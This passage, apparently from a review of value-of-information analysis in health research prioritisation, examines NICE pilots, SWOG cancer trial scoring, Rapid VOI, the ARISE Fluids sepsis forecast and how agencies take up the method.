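To find where the uncertainty came from, Claxton and colleagues sorted the inputs into four groups: risks on aspirin, treatment effects, utilities and costs. Only the treatment effects had a positive EVPPI. Almost all of that value came from the effects on deaths, and very little from the effects on strokes.

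The main reason is that no trial had compared clopidogrel with dipyridamole, so the analysts had to compare each with aspirin and work out the difference. The result combines the uncertainty of both comparisons. For vascular deaths, the two comparisons with aspirin had standard errors of 0.073 and 0.126 on a logarithmic scale. The standard error of the indirect comparison is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 0.145. On those figures, the 95% confidence interval for vascular deaths on dipyridamole with aspirin runs from 19% lower to 42% higher than on clopidogrel.

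The EVPI was £1,008 per patient. About 110,000 people in England and Wales had a first stroke each year, or about 858,000 over ten years after discounting at 6%. The total EVPI was therefore £865 million.

The resulting recommendation was to compare all the drugs directly and measure vascular death as the outcome. NICE's draft guidance had proposed narrower research, on clopidogrel in high-risk patients, such as those with diabetes, and on clopidogrel versus dipyridamole in stroke patients who could not take aspirin. The model's results suggested that comparing clopidogrel with dipyridamole was worthwhile for stroke patients in general.

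The £865 million estimate includes the drugs' apparent effects on deaths from non-vascular causes, which rest on differences of a few deaths between the arms of the trials. There was little reason to expect these drugs to affect such deaths, and Claxton and colleagues thought that including these effects probably overstated the uncertainty. Leaving them out cuts the EVPI to £691 per patient, or about £590 million. Both figures are upper limits on what further research could be worth, because they assume perfect information. The pilot did not estimate the value of a trial of a particular size. A trial large enough to measure differences in deaths would be expensive, but with an upper limit of hundreds of millions of pounds, it could capture a small fraction of the value and still pay for itself.

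### Disagreeing with the committees

NICE's committees had already made research recommendations on these topics, so the team could compare its results with the committees' advice. On flu, the committee had said that any new trial of oseltamivir or zanamivir should also include an older drug, amantadine, and a placebo. The team found that better evidence on clinical effects was worth nothing for zanamivir, about £430,000 for oseltamivir and about £230,000 for amantadine. A typical trial costs far more than any of these amounts.

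Nobody knew how much better people felt on the drugs. In over 45% of the model's runs, patients on oseltamivir had a lower quality of life than untreated patients, even though trials had shown that the drug shortened the illness. A study that measured quality of life could be worth up to £44 million. The committee had also asked for such a study, so the analysis supported one of its requests and gave a reason to drop or redesign another. In the eye-screening case, too, the most valuable missing evidence was about patients' quality of life with and without treatment, rather than how well the home test worked.

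The pilot's summary also presents cytology as a case where the committee's recommendations should not be a priority. This goes too far, even if the low EVPI is right. The committee had mainly asked for comparisons between rival liquid-based products and for research on machines that read the slides. The model compared only liquid-based cytology, the old smear and no screening. Its low EVPI means there is little to gain from more research on whether to switch from the smear. It has no bearing on which product to buy, because the model did not compare products.

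### Framing the decision

Claxton and colleagues concluded that structuring the decision, combining the evidence and describing the uncertainty were harder than the VOI calculations. For the heart drugs, changes to the options and evidence in the model greatly altered the EVPI, though the best treatment stayed the same. The original appraisal compared three ways of using GPAs with usual care, and its model gave an EVPI of £20 million. When the team added clopidogrel as another option, the EVPI rose to £171 million, because clopidogrel had about a one-in-three chance of being the better choice. When they instead left clopidogrel out and used only trials that had followed patients for six months, the EVPI was £389 million.

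An analyst can therefore make research look more valuable by ignoring evidence, or less valuable by ignoring a competing treatment, without changing the advice on what doctors should prescribe. Reviewers who check only that advice would miss the error.

Averaging across patients can also hide differences in which treatment is best. The model described a patient of average risk, so it could not address two of the committee's four research recommendations, which concerned risk factors and particular groups of patients. Philips and colleagues later split the patients by risk. Early treatment with GPAs cost £3,890 per QALY for high-risk patients, but for low-risk patients it cost more than usual care and gave fewer QALYs.

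Sometimes the EVPI depended on the form of an equation. When the flu team calculated quality of life from the number of days with symptoms, instead of using what patients had reported, the EVPI fell from £67 million to £3 million. The £86 million in the table for multiple sclerosis is based on the assumption that the drugs' effects are unrelated. If they all work equally well or equally badly, the EVPI is £42 million. No data existed to show which assumption was closer to the truth.

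Computing time was a serious obstacle in one case. The standard nested simulation of the multiple sclerosis model would have taken 2,841 years, so the team replaced the model with a fast statistical approximation that could handle only 30 of its 128 inputs. Newer methods have largely solved this problem, but they don't help with choosing the options or filling gaps in the evidence.

Claxton and colleagues reply that few of these difficulties are specific to VOI. A committee that discusses the evidence informally also has to decide which trials to trust and which treatments to compare, and can do so without anyone noticing. Building a model requires people to write these choices down, so others can object to them. This is a good argument for building the model but a weaker one for ranking topics by the result, because two teams could make different but reasonable choices and put the same topic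 at opposite ends of the list.

### Where the analysis would fit

The pilot's authors set out two ways for NICE to use the method routinely, without recommending either.

NICE could include VOI in the assessment reports that university teams write for its appraisals, for either selected topics or all of them. The appraisal committee would then see the value of further evidence while deciding whether the NHS should pay for the treatment. This is the better place for VOI in principle, because the cost of withdrawing a treatment and the loss of later trials both bear on that decision. But every assessment team would need people who could do the work, and the main shortage was of analysts able to build adequate probabilistic models.

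Alternatively, NICE could commission the analysis after it had issued guidance, as in the pilot. The results would go to its research and development committee, which did not fund studies itself but promoted topics to bodies such as the Medical Research Council and the Wellcome Trust. This approach would need fewer analysts at first, but they would examine only research that a committee had already recommended, so they could miss very valuable topics. Claxton and colleagues thought NICE could begin this way and move the analysis into the appraisals as more people learned the method.

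Either way, the research committee would be accepting that the purpose of research is to get the most health from the NHS budget, and the authors noted that the committee might not want such a narrow role. VOI estimates would also be available only for subjects that NICE had chosen to examine.

### From ceilings to particular trials

EVPI can rule a topic out, but a funder has to choose among specific studies, each with its own design and cost. In *Value of Information Analysis Informing Adoption and Research Decisions*, Tuffaha, Gordon and Scuffham (2016) did this for a portfolio of health care interventions. They treated the decisions to adopt and to study each intervention as one problem, and ranked the possible studies by ENBS. A topic with a very high EVPI can rank low by ENBS if the only informative trial is slow and expensive.

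Working at this level also helps in choosing what to measure. *The cost-effectiveness of penicillin allergy assessment pathway (PAAP)* estimates the value of a follow-on trial of 1,267 people, the number needed to give the original trial its planned statistical power. The new trial's ENBS would be £17 million if it recorded only clinical outcomes, and £242 million if it also collected data on costs and quality of life. The best size was 840 people, though its ENBS was only about £200,000 higher than the larger trial's.

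In *A practical application of value of information and prospective payback of research*, Andronis, Billingham and colleagues (2016) asked whether a funder needs methods this complex. They valued two British cancer trials using the evidence available when the researchers applied for funding. They valued each trial by both VOI and payback, the older technique based on expected changes in medical practice. The lung cancer trial was designed to compare two platinum drugs, each combined with the same chemotherapy. The prostate cancer trial was designed to test two treatments, separately and together, for cancer that had spread to the bones.

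| | Lung cancer trial | Prostate cancer trial |
|---|---|---|
| Grant requested | £0.34m | £2.54m |
| EVPI | £13.1m | £8.6m |
| EVSI | £9.3m | £3.1m |
| ENBS | £9.0m | £0.55m |
| Net value by payback | £1.9m to £2.4m | £1.5m to £3.3m |

Both trials looked worth funding by either method, but the methods gave different estimates of how good an investment each one was. By VOI, the lung trial would return about £27 beyond its cost for every pound of the grant, and the prostate trial would return 22 pence. By payback, the two trials had similar net values. A funder with a fixed budget should care about the net return per pound at least as much as about the ENBS.

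Andronis and colleagues attribute the higher VOI results partly to the assumption that every doctor will follow the trial's findings. The payback calculation assumes only a partial response. For lung cancer, the analysts assumed that the share of patients on the better treatment would rise from 50% to 75%. This difference cannot explain the prostate trial, where payback gave the higher net value. A more likely reason is that the payback analysis allowed only a one-in-eight chance of an inconclusive result. The analysts chose that number themselves, which is the practice Brennan and colleagues object to.

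The payback weights also had the odd effect of giving the lung trial the highest of its three values in the "pessimistic" version, in which the newer combination would probably fail. In that case the trial would stop doctors from prescribing a treatment that cost more and worked less well, which is worth more than getting them to adopt a slightly better one. Philips and colleagues object more fundamentally that payback treats research as a way to change what doctors do, when the point is to find out what they should do. But a VOI calculation has the opposite fault if it leaves out whether anyone will act on the findings.

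The value-of-information case for the prostate trial was fragile because it depended on how long the results would stay useful. The calculation assumed that they would arrive seven years after the trial started and stay useful for two years. If newer drugs made the results obsolete in less than 20 months, the trial would not be worth its cost.

Payback saved less work than its simplicity suggests. Both methods needed a decision model, and each model took about six months to build. Once the models existed, payback took two weeks and VOI took six.

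### Cases chosen by their analysts

These six months are a useful check on the pilots' timings. Claxton and colleagues had helped develop the method, and for NICE they used models that they or their colleagues had built. They also chose appraisals that already came close to NICE's new modelling standards. Their four weeks therefore show how quickly experts can do the analysis with good models. The earlier pilot is better evidence that the method is practical, since its topics came from the research programme and fell short of the selection criteria. But its six weeks per topic may still be optimistic for a team new to the work.

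The case studies are weaker evidence that VOI would improve a funder's choices. Every EVPI in the NICE table is several times the £1.4 million award for a typical British trial, so a funder using EVPI as a first hurdle would have let all six topics through. Both cancer trials passed as well. VOI could still rank proposals well even if all of them pass, but testing that would require a mix of good and poor proposals and an independent way to tell them apart.

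Nobody lost a grant because of the pilots' estimates, either. A panel may welcome an extra report on a topic but ignore it when money is at stake, or may give it too much weight because it ends in a figure in pounds. Testing this required giving such estimates to reviewers who were deciding on real proposals, as researchers later did at SWOG, an American cancer trials network.

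## Live funding decisions: what reviewers did with the numbers

SWOG is one of the networks that run cancer trials for the US National Cancer Institute. Specialists in one type of cancer draft a proposal, and SWOG's executive committee scores it and decides whether to send it to the institute for funding. The committee meets soon after a proposal is finished, so analysts have about a week to estimate what the trial is worth. Andronis and colleagues had needed around six months to build each of their models.

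### A model made from the proposal

Minimal modelling saves time by using figures that somebody has already worked out. The idea comes from AHRQ's *Minimal Modeling Approaches to Value of Information Analysis for Health Research*, a 2011 report for a US federal health agency. In its simplest form, analysts take patients' outcomes straight from an earlier study instead of modelling the disease. This didn't suit SWOG, because most of its proposals measured something like the time until a cancer grows and gave no way to convert that into length of life. Bennette (2015), in *Prioritizing research*, developed a slightly larger version on nine old SWOG proposals. It works like this:

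1. Take the trial's main outcome and set up a model with at most three states: alive before the event (such as the cancer growing), alive after it, and dead. Give each state a cost and a utility.
2. For usual care, use the survival figures from the proposal's own sample size calculation, and assume that events happen at a constant rate.
3. If the main outcome isn't death, use published analyses of earlier trials to estimate how far a change in that outcome changes survival.
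4. Choose a prior for the effect of the new treatment.
5. Simulate the trial's result at its planned size and length, combine it with the prior, and work out which treatment doctors would then use.
6. Compare the resulting QALYs and costs with those of decisions made without the trial. Average over many simulations and multiply by the number of patients over ten years, allowing for the wait until the trial reports.

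Step 4 is the hardest. Bennette hoped to take the prior from earlier trials of the same treatment in the same kind of patient, but none of the proposals cited one, so she used the record of past cancer trials instead. She gave each new treatment a 60% chance of being at least as good as the old one, and a 25% chance of doing as well as the researchers hoped. For a trial designed to detect a 30% cut in the rate at which cancers grow, those two chances put the best guess at a cut of only 9%, with a 95% range from a 57% cut to a 93% increase, if the prior is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

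Once the process was established, each proposal took one researcher four to five hours, most of it spent finding input values and checking them with clinicians. The method worked for eight of the nine old proposals. It did not work for the ninth, which compared treatments likely to differ in their effect on quality of life but used survival as its main outcome. Bennette points out that such a trial would probably not have told doctors much, and SWOG had rejected the proposal.

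### Nine proposals, scored twice

Carlson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, used the method on nine new proposals between February 2015 and December 2016. They based the prior on either the historical record or a survey of the whole disease committee, because the people proposing a trial tend to be optimistic about it. Executive committee members scored each proposal from 1 (best) to 5, looked at the VOI estimates, and scored it again.

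| Cancer (planned patients) | Estimated value | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown original site (600) | $16.4bn | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Bladder (616) | $2.4bn | 2.75 | 2.50 |
| Breast (276) | $2.4bn | 2.75 | 2.88 |
| Pancreatic (132) | $0.73bn | 2.50 | 2.83 |
| Breast (60) | −$0.03bn | 2.88 | 3.38 |
| Breast (1,000) | −$0.07bn | 2.50 | 2.56 |
| Gastric (219) | −$1.1bn | 2.50 | 3.40 |
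| Colorectal (86) | −$1.1bn | 2.22 | 2.50 |
| Colorectal (102) | −$2.1bn | 3.00 | 4.00 |

Eight of the nine average scores changed, seven of them for the worse. No proposal went from approval to rejection or the reverse. The trial with by far the highest estimate started with the worst score and kept it.

Carlson and colleagues report that the ranking of the proposals changed significantly (P = 0.03). But they used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which on scores like these mainly detects whether the changes go in one direction. Nearly every score got worse, which could happen without any proposal overtaking another. Most of the reordering came from two trials. The bladder trial rose from joint fifth to joint first, and the gastric trial fell from joint second to seventh.

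Scores worsened by an average of 0.55 for the five proposals with negative estimates and 0.05 for the four with positive estimates. Reviewers seem to have responded to whether an estimate was positive or negative, if not to its size. Carlson and colleagues found no statistically significant link between the estimates and the changes in score, but nine proposals are too few to rule one out.

The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The same people scored each proposal twice, and they might have been harsher the second time regardless of what they saw in between. Asking them to rescore some proposals without the estimates would have shown how much of the shift came from rescoring alone. Voting was also anonymous, so the researchers had only average scores and couldn't tell whether a few members were responsible for most of the change.

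Of the twelve members who answered the survey at the end, five (42%) supported adding the analysis to SWOG's process, five were neutral and two were against. Nine had also answered a survey at the start, and their average rating of how much a trial's economic value matters rose from 3.8 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Of the eleven factors they rated, this was the only one that changed significantly. The analysis was at least quick enough to use. PCORI, the US institute that paid for the study, says it takes under a week per proposal, compared with several months for the usual method.

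Following the VOI estimates could have greatly changed SWOG's choices. Bennette took an older set of nine trials and compared those SWOG had approved with the best alternative selection. The alternative needed about 200 fewer patients and had an estimated health value of $26.3 billion, against $11.3 billion for SWOG's own choices. But the comparison uses the VOI estimates themselves to measure success, so the size of the gain depends on their accuracy.

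### How a trial can be worth less than nothing

Five of SWOG's nine estimates were negative, although a true EVSI can't be. An ENBS can be negative because it subtracts the trial's cost, and *Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective* found a negative ENBS for most of the designs it compared for a trial of an online programme to help people keep weight off. But trial costs can't explain SWOG's negative estimates. The published method has no step for subtracting them, and the lowest estimate was −$2.1 billion for a trial with 102 patients, which would cost far less than that.

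The negative figures come from step 5, where the analysts decide what doctors would do. For Bennette's test proposals, they assumed doctors would switch to a new treatment once there was at least an 80% chance that it worked better, whatever it cost. The project's final report, *Can value-of-Information estimates help funding organizations prioritize which cancer studies to fund?* (Ramsey 2018), also describes treatment decisions based on health benefits. The analysts counted the costs only afterwards. But the proof that EVSI can't be negative assumes that the people acting on the evidence are trying to maximise the same net benefit the analyst measures.

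Suppose a new drug adds $100,000 to the cost of treating each patient. It has a 25% chance of working, in which case each patient gains 0.4 QALYs, worth $60,000 at $150,000 per QALY. Without a trial, doctors stay with the old drug. If a trial shows that the new one works, they switch, and the health system pays $100,000 per patient for $60,000 of health. The trial is therefore worth 25% of −$40,000, or −$10,000 per patient. A payer that weighed costs would refuse the drug at that price whatever the trial found, so the trial would be worth zero to that payer.

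Carlson and colleagues' results fit this account. When they left out treatment costs, all nine estimates were positive, from $0.13 billion to $16.5 billion. Bennette's estimates for the eight older proposals she could model were also all positive without costs, but five turned negative when she included them. The estimate for one prostate cancer trial fell from $14,700 per patient to −$77,300.

These figures may be fair forecasts of the trials' effects in the United States, where doctors often adopt treatments on health grounds alone. But they are odd as advice to a research funder, because following them would mean not finding out whether a drug works in case the country then pays too much for it. A lower price or a payer willing to refuse coverage would solve the problem, but SWOG controls neither.

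The researchers proposing trials made much the same complaint. They felt the analysis penalised them for drug prices that they didn't set and that would change over time. One SWOG member told Bennette, "You can't say an improvement in survival is a negative because of costs." In response, the analysts also showed the committee an estimate without treatment costs. Researchers who studied rare cancers objected to the population totals, which favour common diseases, and the analysts added per-patient figures.

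The complaint about prices is a good one. In the invented example, cutting the drug's extra cost from $100,000 to $20,000 changes the value of the trial from −$10,000 per patient to +$10,000, and such a cut could happen within the ten years the estimates cover. But changing prices are a weaker argument for ignoring costs altogether. A slightly smaller group of SWOG members thought ignoring them would be "naïve and shortsighted", because cancer treatment had become so expensive. Others noted that some trials test ways to stop early cancers from progressing, which could save money later.

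### Rapid VOI and the shoulder trial

British researchers have since cut the work further. Glynn, Gc and colleagues, in *Rapid assessment of the need for evidence*, describe a method called Rapid VOI that has no disease model at all. It measures the value of a study in units of the study's own main outcome. Glynn (2019), in *Practical Methods to Support Research Prioritisation Decisions*, had tried it on six past NIHR proposals. The calculation takes nine inputs:

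- the main outcome
- how patients do on current care
- the new treatment's estimated effect, with its uncertainty
- the number of patients a year
- the smallest improvement that would justify switching
- the cost of the study
- how long the study will take
- how long its results will stay useful
- the discount rate

A typical grant application already includes most of these inputs. Anyone can enter them in a free online tool called RANE (Rapid Assessment of the Need for Evidence).

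Glynn and colleagues use the example of a proposal that the NIHR funded, which included a Rapid VOI analysis. After surgery for torn shoulder tendons, patients normally wear a sling for four weeks. The proposed trial would test whether they do better if they take it off and start moving the arm as soon as they feel able. The main outcome was a score for pain and disability at 12 weeks, from 0 (best) to 100. In a pilot trial, early movement lowered the score by 5.5 points on average, with a 95% interval from 19.8 points better to 8.7 points worse. That leaves a 22% chance that early movement is the wrong choice.

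Averaged over all the possibilities, choosing early movement on this evidence loses about 0.95 points per patient compared with knowing the truth. With 9,000 operations a year, that is 8,584 points a year. Over 20 years, after discounting and leaving out the 4.5 years before the trial would report, the total is 87,727 points. The trial would cost £1.8 million, or £21 for each point of loss avoided. Glynn and colleagues estimate that a point is worth 0.00471 QALYs, which makes the cost about £4,500 per QALY, far below NICE's threshold.

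That is a best case, because RANE calculates EVPI rather than EVSI, but the difference is small here. The trial planned to recruit 319 patients per arm, and the pilot had about 36, so by the normal loss formula the trial would capture nearly nine-tenths of the value of perfect information. The assumption that the results stay useful for 20 years matters more, because no data exist on how fast shoulder rehabilitation changes. If the results stayed useful for only ten years, the cost would rise to roughly £10,000 per QALY, which is still good value.

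The result depends more on the smallest improvement considered worthwhile. The £21 figure applies if any improvement at all justifies the switch. If early movement had to be at least 6 points better, perhaps because of side effects, the pilot's estimate of 5.5 points would leave the choice almost even. The trial would then be worth nearly three times as much, and each point would cost £7.

Waiting for the trial's results could also lose patients far more than the trial is worth. If early movement really is 5.5 points better on average, giving it to all 9,000 patients would avoid 49,500 points a year, or more than 220,000 over the 4.5 years of the trial. Under Claxton's original rule, the NHS should let patients take off their slings now. A surgeon could reasonably reply that a score at 12 weeks doesn't show whether the repaired tendon holds. The trial measures that at 12 months, but only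 as a secondary outcome, and Rapid VOI can account for secondary outcomes only through the smallest worthwhile improvement.

A funder comparing proposals would still have to decide how many points on a shoulder scale are worth one death avoided, unless someone converts both into QALYs. The NIHR's decision to fund this trial is only weak evidence that the analysis helped, because nobody knows how the panel would have scored the application without it.

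Guidance on much smaller studies now also includes a simple VOI test. Trial Forge, which publishes guidance on running trials more efficiently, had five criteria for deciding whether a method of running trials needed further testing, but in practice they were unlikely ever to lead anyone to stop testing. *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2*, from January 2026, adds a sixth criterion based on VOI.

### A sepsis forecast and its result

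One trial allows a direct comparison between a forecast and what happened. In *A pilot study to prospectively estimate the health and economic return*, Tuffaha and Birch (2022) set out to value two trials for the Australian Clinical Trials Alliance, using the trials' grant applications. One research network asked them to remove its trial, which left ARISE Fluids, a trial for people who arrive at hospital with septic shock (dangerously low blood pressure caused by infection). Doctors usually give large amounts of fluid first and then drugs called vasopressors to raise blood pressure. The trial tested giving less fluid and starting the drugs sooner.

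The main outcome was the number of days, out of the first 90, that a patient was alive and out of hospital. Tuffaha and Birch assumed that the new approach would add seven days, with a 16% chance that it would add none. The expected loss from this uncertainty was 0.55 days per patient. Resolving it was worth A$66 million over ten years, with 8,000 patients a year and each day valued at A$1,900, the cost of a day in hospital. They added A$85 million for the value of persuading doctors to use the better approach, assuming that 10% of patients would then receive it. The expected return on a grant of A$2.3 million was almost A$65 per dollar.

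Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in June. Among 963 patients at 51 hospitals, the median was 76 days in both groups. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.7 days worse to 2.7 days better, which excludes the seven-day gain. Slightly more patients died with the new approach (16.4% against 14.4%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

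The A$85 million never materialised. It was not an expected value, because Tuffaha and Birch calculated the benefit if the trial confirmed the seven days and didn't multiply it by the chance that it would. They also assumed that doctors wouldn't use the new approach without the trial, which is inconsistent with the A$66 million, a measure of the harm from doctors doing so when the approach is worse.

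The A$66 million is harder to judge. It is an average over everything the trial might have found, and Tuffaha and Birch had allowed for the possibility of no benefit. Measured in days out of hospital, a finding of no difference is worth almost nothing, because patients do equally well either way. But the trial also found fluid on the lungs in 0.6% of patients on the new approach and 5.0% of the others, although Peake and colleagues warn that biased reporting may explain part of this. More patients on the new approach went to intensive care (76.5%, against 67.8% of the others), which would mean about 700 extra admissions a year if the difference held across Australia. The forecast had assumed almost no difference in costs. MRINZ's *Landmark Australasian Study Finds No Survival Benefit from Earlier Vasopressors*, an announcement by a New Zealand institute that took part, quotes one of the lead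 researchers as saying that doctors can use either approach. Hospitals short of intensive care beds might now prefer to start with fluids, a benefit that the forecast left out.

The forecast's main weakness was that Tuffaha and Birch used the improvement the trial was designed to detect, seven days, as their best estimate of the true improvement. That implies a 50% chance of reaching the target, twice what Bennette assumed based on past cancer trials. With Bennette's percentages, the best estimate would fall to about two days. The value of resolving the uncertainty would rise roughly fourfold, to around A$260 million, because the choice between the two approaches would be much closer. So optimism about a treatment can make a trial of it look less valuable. A more realistic prior would have raised the estimated value of this trial, which found no difference.

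### Do the estimates come true?

There is very little evidence on whether VOI estimates predict the value that trials later deliver. No published study appears to have compared a set of estimates made before the trials began with the trials' results. ARISE Fluids is a single case, and Tuffaha and Birch published their forecast four months after the trial started recruiting.

They also cite an earlier evaluation of 25 completed Australian trials, which estimated a return of A$51 for every dollar of grants from the country's main medical research council. That is close to the A$65 forecast for ARISE Fluids, but it doesn't validate the method, because the evaluators calculated returns from the results of selected trials and had no forecasts to compare them with. The 10% uptake rate in the ARISE Fluids forecast also came from an evaluation of Australian network trials, so the two figures may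 be close partly because they share an assumption.

Researchers have tested one input to VOI estimates, patient recruitment, more carefully. A trial that can't find enough patients usually teaches doctors little, however valuable its question. Bennette looked at 787 US cancer trials that opened between 2000 and 2011, and found that 18% had closed with less than half their planned number of patients or were on course to do so. A statistical model using facts known before a trial starts, such as the number of competing trials, could partly predict which ones. Given one trial that failed to recruit and one that succeeded, the model would assign the failed trial a higher risk about 73% of the time. Bennette checked this by resampling the same trials, so the model may do less well on new ones. SWOG's VOI estimates used the recruitment rates forecast in the proposals by the people who wanted to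 run the trials.

A proper test of VOI would need many trials, because most of the expected value comes from the minority that change a decision. If analysts gave each of 50 trials a 20% chance of reversing current advice, about ten should do so. Two reversals, or 25, would mean the priors were badly wrong. The money values would be harder to check, since nobody sees how patients would have fared without the trial. SWOG's nine proposals from 2015 and 2016 would be a reasonable start, but the funded ones can reveal only some of the errors, because a trial rejected for too low an estimate never produces the result that would expose the mistake.

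## Surveys and records: how far agencies use the method

The pilots for NICE and the NHS programme showed that analysts could value research topics in a few weeks, but twenty years later few agencies ask them to. Health care has better records of decisions, patient numbers and costs than most fields whose funders might copy the method, so it matters why health agencies have used it so little.

### Two counts of British reports

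The NIHR's HTA programme publishes final reports on the projects it funds, including the assessments that independent teams write for NICE. *Use of Value of Information in UK Health Technology Assessments* (Mohiuddin, Fenwick and Payne, 2015) reviewed the 512 reports from 2004 to 2013. Of these, 203 had both a systematic review and an economic model, which together supply most of what a VOI analysis needs. Only 25 of the 203, about one in eight, used VOI, and just four calculated an EVSI.

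Most of the 25 teams calculated only an upper limit on the value of further research. Eight calculated the EVPI alone, and another 13 added the EVPPI. The subjects ranged from earwax removal to screening for oral cancer. One team, studying an antibody treatment for sepsis, set out to value a particular trial.

Mohiuddin and colleagues concluded that the use of VOI was growing more slowly than the number of reports. It may hardly have grown at all, since their reference list dates 12 of the 25 reports to 2004–2008 and 13 to 2009–2013.

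Espinoza and Gauthier (2022) later searched the programme's next 693 reports for VOI terms and found much the same. Their results appear in *Use of Value of Information in the Context of the Cancer Drug*, a conference abstract from a consultancy.

| | 2004 to 2013 | 2014 to spring 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All HTA reports | 512 | 693 |
| Reports using VOI | 25 (4.9%) | 30 (4.3%) |
| EVPI only | 8 | 14 |
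| EVPI and EVPPI | 13 | 10 |
| EVSI, alone or with the others | 4 | 2 |
| Type not given | 0 | 4 |

At most six reports in more than eight years included an EVSI, counting all four unclassified reports. The overall trend in VOI use is harder to judge because it depends on which reports could have used VOI. Espinoza and Gauthier classed only 130 of the 693 reports as reviews with an evaluation or as economic models. If all 30 VOI reports were among those 130, the share using VOI rose from 12% to 23%. But the two reviews may have sorted reports differently, and the number of VOI reports per year rose only from 2.5 to about 3.6.

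Neither count covers the submissions that drug companies send to NICE, which are the basis of most appraisals. The best guide to what those submissions contain is NICE's instructions to companies.

### What NICE asks for

NICE asks companies for nearly everything that goes into an EVPI. They run their models probabilistically and report the "error probability", the chance that a treatment is not cost-effective. Where possible, they also estimate how many patients could have the treatment and how quickly the NHS would take it up. They can add a chart of ongoing and planned studies, showing which uncertainties each might reduce and when.

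Committees then have to consider the likelihood of a wrong decision and its consequences for patients and the NHS. A VOI analysis multiplies the likelihood by the consequences. NICE's detailed rules on uncertainty don't require that calculation, so a committee sees the chance of error as a number and usually weighs the consequences by discussion.

Without the missing step, a committee has only the error probabilities to go on and may worry more about the wrong drug. The drug with the higher chance of error can have a far smaller expected loss, as in the invented examples at the start.

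Under NICE's rules for appraisals of several medicines at once and for HealthTech (devices, diagnostics and digital products), an external assessment group "may include" an analysis of the value of reducing uncertainties. This group is the independent team that examines the evidence for a committee. Most medicines instead go through a single technology appraisal, in which the company builds the model and the assessment group reviews it.

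Uncertainty also counts against a treatment more than it would under Claxton's original rule. NICE tells committees to be more cautious when they are less sure of the evidence, and to want more certainty as the effect on NHS resources grows. It allows exceptions for rare diseases, children and complex new technologies, where good evidence is hard to collect. A committee may therefore reject a treatment with little evidence, or demand a lower price, without anyone estimating what better evidence would be worth.

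### How NICE decides that more evidence is needed

A committee can recommend that a treatment be used only in research, in which case the NHS isn't required to fund it. Before doing so, the committee has to consider the potential value to the NHS of further evidence and of reconsidering the decision once the findings arrive. That is close to a definition of EVSI in words. The committee also considers whether anyone is likely to commission the study and report it successfully, how long that would take, and any ethical or practical problems. It can ask research funders for advice, and it doesn't have to quantify any of these considerations.

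Managed access, NICE's temporary funding for promising medicines, has a more detailed procedure. The company proposes a price and a plan that names the main clinical uncertainties, the outcomes to measure, the sources of data and the time needed. NICE checks the plan and sends its findings to the committee 28 days before the meeting. It asks whether:

- the company can collect and analyse the data in a reasonable time
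- the extra work for patients, clinicians and the NHS is proportionate
- the data are reasonably likely to be enough to support adoption
- collection can start as soon as patients get the medicine
- there are ethical or other obstacles.

The committee considers the plan only if it has already decided against routine funding. It makes sense for NICE to ask whether the data could support adoption, because unfavourable data would leave that decision unchanged. But the value of the data also depends on how many patients would gain and by how much. Suppose two medicines each have a 30% chance of proving cost-effective. If they did, the first would bring a net benefit of £500 to each of 200 patients a year, and the second £5,000 to each of 20,000. Settling the question is worth £30,000 a year for the first medicine and £30 million for the second, yet both could pass all five checks. A committee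 would notice the difference in patient numbers, but the procedure gives it no common scale for comparing the value of the data with the cost of collecting them.

Managed access would be a natural place to use VOI because the committee has a model, a named uncertainty and a proposed study with a deadline. At the deadline, NICE can't extend the arrangement with a second managed access recommendation. If it then rejects the medicine, new patients lose access. Espinoza and Gauthier point out that the Cancer Drugs Fund, one of the two funds that pay for these medicines, doesn't require VOI. They argue that VOI could show how far data from routine care would resolve the uncertainty.

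The NIHR also relies on judgment to assess the value of an answer, though applicants can include a VOI estimate, as the shoulder team did.

### The Dutch requirement

*A Roadmap to the Use of Value of Information Analysis*, a 2024 conference abstract by Grimm, Glynn and colleagues, compared the Netherlands with Australia, Canada, England and Wales, and Norway. The researchers filled in a questionnaire for each jurisdiction from public documents, their own experience and consultations with the agencies. Of these jurisdictions, only the Netherlands required value of information analysis in health technology assessment submissions from October 2024.

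The comparison covers five health systems and leaves out large ones such as Germany, France and the United States. The researchers belong to a network that promotes the method, so they had good reason to look for users.

An agency can also require VOI without deciding to price research. The roadmap describes three uses for VOI: assessing the risk of a wrong decision, identifying the inputs that cause that risk, and evaluating research. EVPI and EVPPI are enough for the first two, which mainly help a payer judge a drug or negotiate its price. Only the third needs an EVSI. Dutch submissions could therefore all contain VOI without estimating the value of any particular study.

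Dutch researchers Grimm, Pouwels and colleagues had already followed an attempt to use VOI in a real decision, which they describe in *Implementation Barriers to Value of Information Analysis in Health Technology Decision Making*. The decision was whether to screen women for breast cancer with ordinary digital mammography or with tomosynthesis, which combines X-ray images from several angles into a layered picture of the breast. The researchers attended steering committee meetings, met the analysts regularly and listed the barriers to using VOI. They sorted the list using an established model of how innovations spread, then discussed it at a workshop with patients' representatives, clinicians, regulators, policy advisers, researchers and industry.

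The workshop agreed on five groups of barriers:

- features of VOI analysis itself
- the attitudes of the people involved
- the skills and knowledge of analysts and policy makers
- how ready the wider system was
- how the organisation put the method into practice.

Some of the problems arose before the VOI calculation, when participants had trouble stating the aim of the assessment, building the economic model and dealing with uncertainty in general. This matches the York pilots, where framing the decision was harder than the arithmetic. The proposed remedies were training, new tools, and changes to the organisation and its culture.

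Watching a decision as it happens is better than asking people afterwards why they didn't use a method. But this study covered one decision in one country, and its list of barriers doesn't show which mattered most. We can't tell from this study whether an agency that trained its analysts and changed nothing else would start using VOI.

### How trial networks set priorities

Most groups that choose trials rely on discussion. In *Approaches to prioritising research for clinical trial networks*, Morton, Tuffaha and colleagues (2022) found 78 published prioritisation exercises from 2000 to January 2020 and sorted them by method.

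| Approach | Exercises | Typical methods |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretative | 57 (73%) | Consensus meetings, surveys of experts, patient partnerships |
| Blended | 14 (18%) | Discussion combined with scores against set criteria |
| Quantitative | 6 (8%) | VOI, payback |
| Other | 1 (1%) | |

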